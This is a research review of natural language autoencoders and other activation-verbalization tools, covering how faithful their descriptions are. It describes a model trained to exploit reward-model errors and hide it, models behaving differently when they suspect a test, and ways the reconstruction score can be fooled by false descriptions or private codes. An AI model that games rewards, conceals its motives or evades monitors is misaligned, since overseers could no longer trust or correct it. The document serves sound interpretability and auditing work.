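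The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs in the paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the descriptions readable.

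### How guesses enter at both ends

The verbalizer is a language model, so it can turn a vague cue into a specific statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. In the original text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the sentence gives someone's real name, but it supplied the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

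The reconstructor can rebuild an activation well from a description that gets only a few details right. Suppose an activation comes from a letter complaining to a bank about a £40 charge, and the description mentions a formal complaint to a bank about £75. The reconstructor outputs an activation typical of complaints to banks. If the amount has little effect on the activation, the error is about the same as it would be with the correct amount, so training does little to correct the mistake.

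Šekrst and Geld conclude that the round trip tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, and that a false description can be sufficient. They compare this to the debate about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In both cases, people treat text that a model learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process.

The score can also fail to reward a true and informative claim. Lek and colleagues show that when a description leaves several activations possible, the best single output points along their mean μ, and its expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "left or right" excludes half of the possibilities, so it provides one bit of information. But left and right cancel out, so the mean is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no description.

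### Anthropic's own checks

#### Rewriting the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked for steganography, meaning information hidden in a text's wording rather than its ordinary meaning. They rewrote descriptions in several ways and gave the new versions to the reconstructor.

| Change to the description | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Small drop |
| Translation into French | Small drop |
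| Shuffled order of the passages | Small drop |
| Rewrite that removes contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
| Summary in two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

The first three changes preserve the meaning, and the drop they caused did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore gets little information from the exact wording or order. The other two changes remove content, so a larger drop is not evidence of a hidden code.

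This check doesn't test whether the content is true. A French translation of the description of Jonn Hart would still contain the name Kristopher Ellis, and if the reconstructor had learned to use that name as a cue, it could still do so.

#### Deleting claims

Next, the researchers ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model split each description into claims and check them against the text. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy for individual descriptions, so the reconstruction error is only weak evidence of whether a claim is true.

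A false claim can help the reconstructor if it is related to the text. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. This false claim still gave the reconstructor the right country and subject.

#### Accuracy by specificity

Claims about a text's theme were accurate 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% for claims about details such as quotations. True claims also recurred more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur. However, errors can recur too, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all, so recurrence is not independent confirmation.

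#### Steering with edited text

The last check tests whether a description has any connection to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it", and completed the rhyme with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the outputs. They then added this direction to the real activation with strength α:

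h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

Adding a "mouse" direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment used an edit that did not name the outcome. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. Its behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

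These results show that the reconstructor turns words into directions whose effects on the target model roughly match the words' meanings, but they are weaker evidence that the original description was accurate. The reconstructor has its own representation of a mouse, so it could produce a "mouse" direction even if the original activation did not represent a rabbit. A stricter control would make the same edit to the description of an unrelated activation and steer with the difference between the two reconstructions.

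### Claims that the score does not depend on

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested individual claims in the descriptions from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. It replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. The reconstruction score was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. But changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims. The score stayed high when the descriptions were paraphrased but fell sharply when their content words were masked, so it depended mainly on the gist of the description.

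The 2.1% is a lower bound, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7.5%. Descriptions also repeat ideas. Almost every passage in the description of the couplet mentioned a rabbit, so changing one mention would leave the others in place. An experimenter testing whether an idea matters should change every mention of it together.

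#### Private codes

The same paper used artificial stories built from templates, so that all the facts an activation could contain were known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false words in the description. Paraphrasing the description does not remove such a code if the paraphrase keeps the false words.

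A second reconstructor revealed the codes, because it had not been trained on the verbalizer's output and so could not have learned any private convention. For the facts affected by codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. This test changes the decoder while keeping the code fixed, and it could be run on any NLA.

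The score also protects poorly against deception. In an experiment on the small model Pythia-160M, an adversary replaced a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that gave the best score. This removed about 87% of the score penalty for the false word. The paper's remedy, RECAP, trains the target model itself to keep chosen facts easy for a linear probe to read. A separate probe could then distinguish the lies from true claims, but the protection covers only facts chosen in advance.

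#### More informative and less accurate

Lek and colleagues measured the usefulness and accuracy of the descriptions separately. One language model answered questions from the description alone, and another compared each claim with the original text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released, the first model picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases. The second classified 76% to 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted by the text. Some of those claims may concern the described model's predictions of later text, which the earlier text cannot confirm.

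They also used a version of the same-category shuffle. For a question with the correct answer y, they compared the description of the right text with one of a very similar text that has a different answer:

separation = log p(y | own description) − log p(y | similar text's description)

If one text has Alice lending Bob a book and the other has Bob lending it to Alice, a description that mentions only a loan gives a separation of zero. During training, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats, so the descriptions came to include more detail specific to each text. Part of the separation comes from the wrong description misleading the reader, so Lek and colleagues also report the gain over giving no description.

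The evidence on how accuracy changes during training is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in NLAs for Claude models stayed roughly constant. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased with FVE. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Quantities that drift during training will correlate whether or not one causes another, so this does not prove that better reconstruction causes the errors.

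Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. This rewards claims like "left or right" in the example above. The descriptions were about as useful as the standard method's, and a smaller share of their claims was unsupported, for example 61% instead of 78% for Gemma-3-12B. Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward also favours any claim that helps predict the activation, whether or not the claim is true.

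### Training on false descriptions

If good reconstruction required accurate descriptions, an NLA that starts from false ones would have to correct them or score badly. In 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's released code. They asked Claude to identify the features a model would use, then write something related but false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The rest of the training was standard. Another Claude model judged what share of the claims was plausible, meaning true of the text.

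| | Ordinary descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, so comparing them by FVE would not have shown that one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the false descriptions and made the ordinary ones less accurate.

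One proposed explanation is that a few true cues are enough for a good reconstruction. Even when instructed to write only false statements, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. The last paragraph of a description deals with the final token, and earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the others has little effect. The researchers trained an NLA on the last paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 with fewer training steps. Like the topic in code A, the final token may account for most of the score but little of what a reader wants to know.

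The other explanation is that the false statements vary consistently with the text. If Claude's inventions about baking differ from its inventions about dogs, the reconstructor can learn which inventions go with which subject. Both explanations may be right. An independent reconstructor trained only on accurate descriptions would help separate them, because it could use the true cues but would not have learned these associations.

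Training removed content that was useless for reconstruction. In a separate run, the researchers ended every starting description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." It disappeared within 100 training steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it could not reduce the reconstruction error, and it took up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. Training is less likely to remove a false statement that varies with the text, because such a statement can reduce the error.

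These results come from one small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Larger models or more data might reduce the problem. But even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, although the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61). This is further evidence that FVE does not rank NLAs by accuracy.

### Knowledge that comes from the verbalizer

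NLAs are one of several methods that use one language model to describe another's activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined two older ones. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without training it for the task, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Neither is trained by reconstruction, but both rely on a verbalizer with extensive knowledge.

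Li and colleagues started with a benchmark from earlier work, which asks for facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the verbalizer's base model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

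The activations gave no advantage on average, so a good score on this benchmark does not show that a method reads anything from the target model beyond its input. In a second test, another model reconstructed the input text from the activations, and an ordinary language model answered from the reconstructed text, also with an average accuracy of 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

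To tell the two sources of knowledge apart, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. When people's countries and tastes matched what their names suggest, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled these attributes among the people before training the target, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the original biographies better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When the countries were invented too, accuracy was zero.

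These failures may also have occurred because the attributes were hard to find in the activations, which came from layers 1 to 15. In a related test, a linear probe did no better than the verbalizers. The reverse test, in which Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, avoids this problem. A faithful description of the target's activations could not have contained these facts, yet LIT gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were correct by chance, but even the list of possible answers came from the verbalizer rather than the activations.

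Li and colleagues recommend evaluations that depend on what only the target knows, and their experiments supply the baselines:

1. Give the verbalizer's base model the input text instead of the activation, and report the gain over that score.
2. Ask about facts that only the target has learned, either through extra training or because its training data is more recent.
3. Choose inputs to which the two models respond differently, and check whether the verbalizer's answer changes to the target's when it receives the target's activations.

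An NLA does not meet the last two conditions by default, because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. An experimenter could train the target on new facts after the NLA is complete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully. They also acknowledge that a model with access to the full input would do well on their five evaluations of informativeness, so they use these evaluations only to compare NLAs with each other.

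#### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a researcher's questions about an activation instead of writing a free description. Anthropic trained such oracles on questions about a model's instructions, on yes-or-no questions about texts, and on predicting the text before or after an activation. In one test, the target model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the experimenter asked the oracle for the word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, although they had not been trained on activations from the altered target models.

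Anthropic warns that oracles may be too expressive. A model's activations may represent several facts about a user without representing the conclusion that the user is Irish, and an oracle could infer that conclusion itself. The question also gives the oracle a cue, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. They consider an unprompted description stronger evidence because nobody has suggested an answer to the verbalizer.

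### Reasoning within a single forward pass

A forward pass is one run through a model's layers, which produces one token. A model can do some reasoning during this pass without writing it out, and an NLA might reveal that reasoning. Researchers tested this on about 900 competition mathematics problems, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer immediately, and the NLAs described the activation just before the answer.

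The researchers compared each reconstruction with the average direction of the activations at that position. This corrected FVE measures improvement over the average for one kind of text instead of the average for all text. For Qwen, the average was closer to the real activation than the NLA's reconstruction, so the corrected FVE would be negative. The researchers then used variants of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, and the average was closer than the reconstructions from all three NLAs. Gemma's NLA still detected the differences between variants, while Qwen's apparently did not. A reconstruction can contain information about a detail even if noise elsewhere makes its total error large.

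The table gives the results for Gemma on the 123 easiest problems. Those for Llama were similar.

| The description | 45 correct answers | 78 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% |
| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% |
| Contains something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

A correct answer is easier to guess from the problem than a particular wrong one, so the gap between the columns is consistent with a verbalizer that recovers the problem and guesses the rest. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. The activation could be reconstructed as well from the best of ten invented descriptions as from the real one. A single invented description usually did worse, and picking the best of ten gives the invented descriptions an unfair advantage because it requires the real activation. The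 real descriptions may therefore contain more than the problem statement, but the reconstruction results do not show that they reveal the reasoning.

One description seemed to explain why Gemma mistakenly gave the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that behaves like a prime in a standard test, as its answer. According to the description, Gemma was looking for such a number. Removing this from the description and steering with the difference made Gemma answer correctly. But the corresponding direction from a different problem also corrected the answer 17% of the time, and another Claude model guessed the mistake without seeing the description.

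An oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer evidence of guessing. Given the activations over the problem text, it often wrote a convincing solution with the right answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong. This suggests that the oracle recovered the problem and solved it itself. The models in these tests may also do little hidden reasoning, in which case even a perfect description would include little of it.

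### Auditing and monitoring

Descriptions with many false claims can still help an investigator find something true, as long as it can be confirmed another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

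Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. An automated investigator had to find the cause of this model's odd behaviour. With an NLA, the investigator could succeed without access to the model's training data, which Anthropic had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA's training texts did not mention the reward-model errors.

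The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered target model, so it had the hidden knowledge in its weights. This makes little difference to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, because the verbalizer's knowledge came from the target, but it does matter for a claim that the target was using that knowledge at a particular token. The results also depended on the layer, since NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models.

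#### Signs that a model suspects a test

A model may behave better than it would in real use if it detects signs that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 activation descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of transcripts in a sample of real coding sessions and more than 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model's written output never mentioned a test.

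The real sessions are an essential control because a transcript is flagged if any one of 50 descriptions triggers an alarm, which magnifies errors. If each description had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, 78% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. Only 4% were, so false alarms are much rarer than that.

The measure also behaved as predicted in two other tests. Steering the model towards signs of a test raised the measure on all six evaluations and steering away lowered it, while more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven. But a verbalizer that recognises a benchmark by itself would also react to a more realistic prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think such recognition is less likely with an NLA than with a follow-up question, because the verbalizer sees only one activation. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate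 how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

#### Predicting behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no benefit in a different task, in which an automated predictor read a transcript and judged whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. As a baseline, the same predictor received only the transcript. In one example, renaming the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced how often Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function from 26 of 30 attempts to 1 of 30.

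None of the NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs improved on that baseline. Replacing the predictor with models from two other companies did not change the result. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the edit mattered, they stated a causal link between the two only 0.6% of the time. Unlike the hidden motives in auditing tests, these behaviours arose without special training, and the transcript already contained many of the clues.

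Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need to monitor what happens inside its models. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the company's interpretability team had shifted towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.
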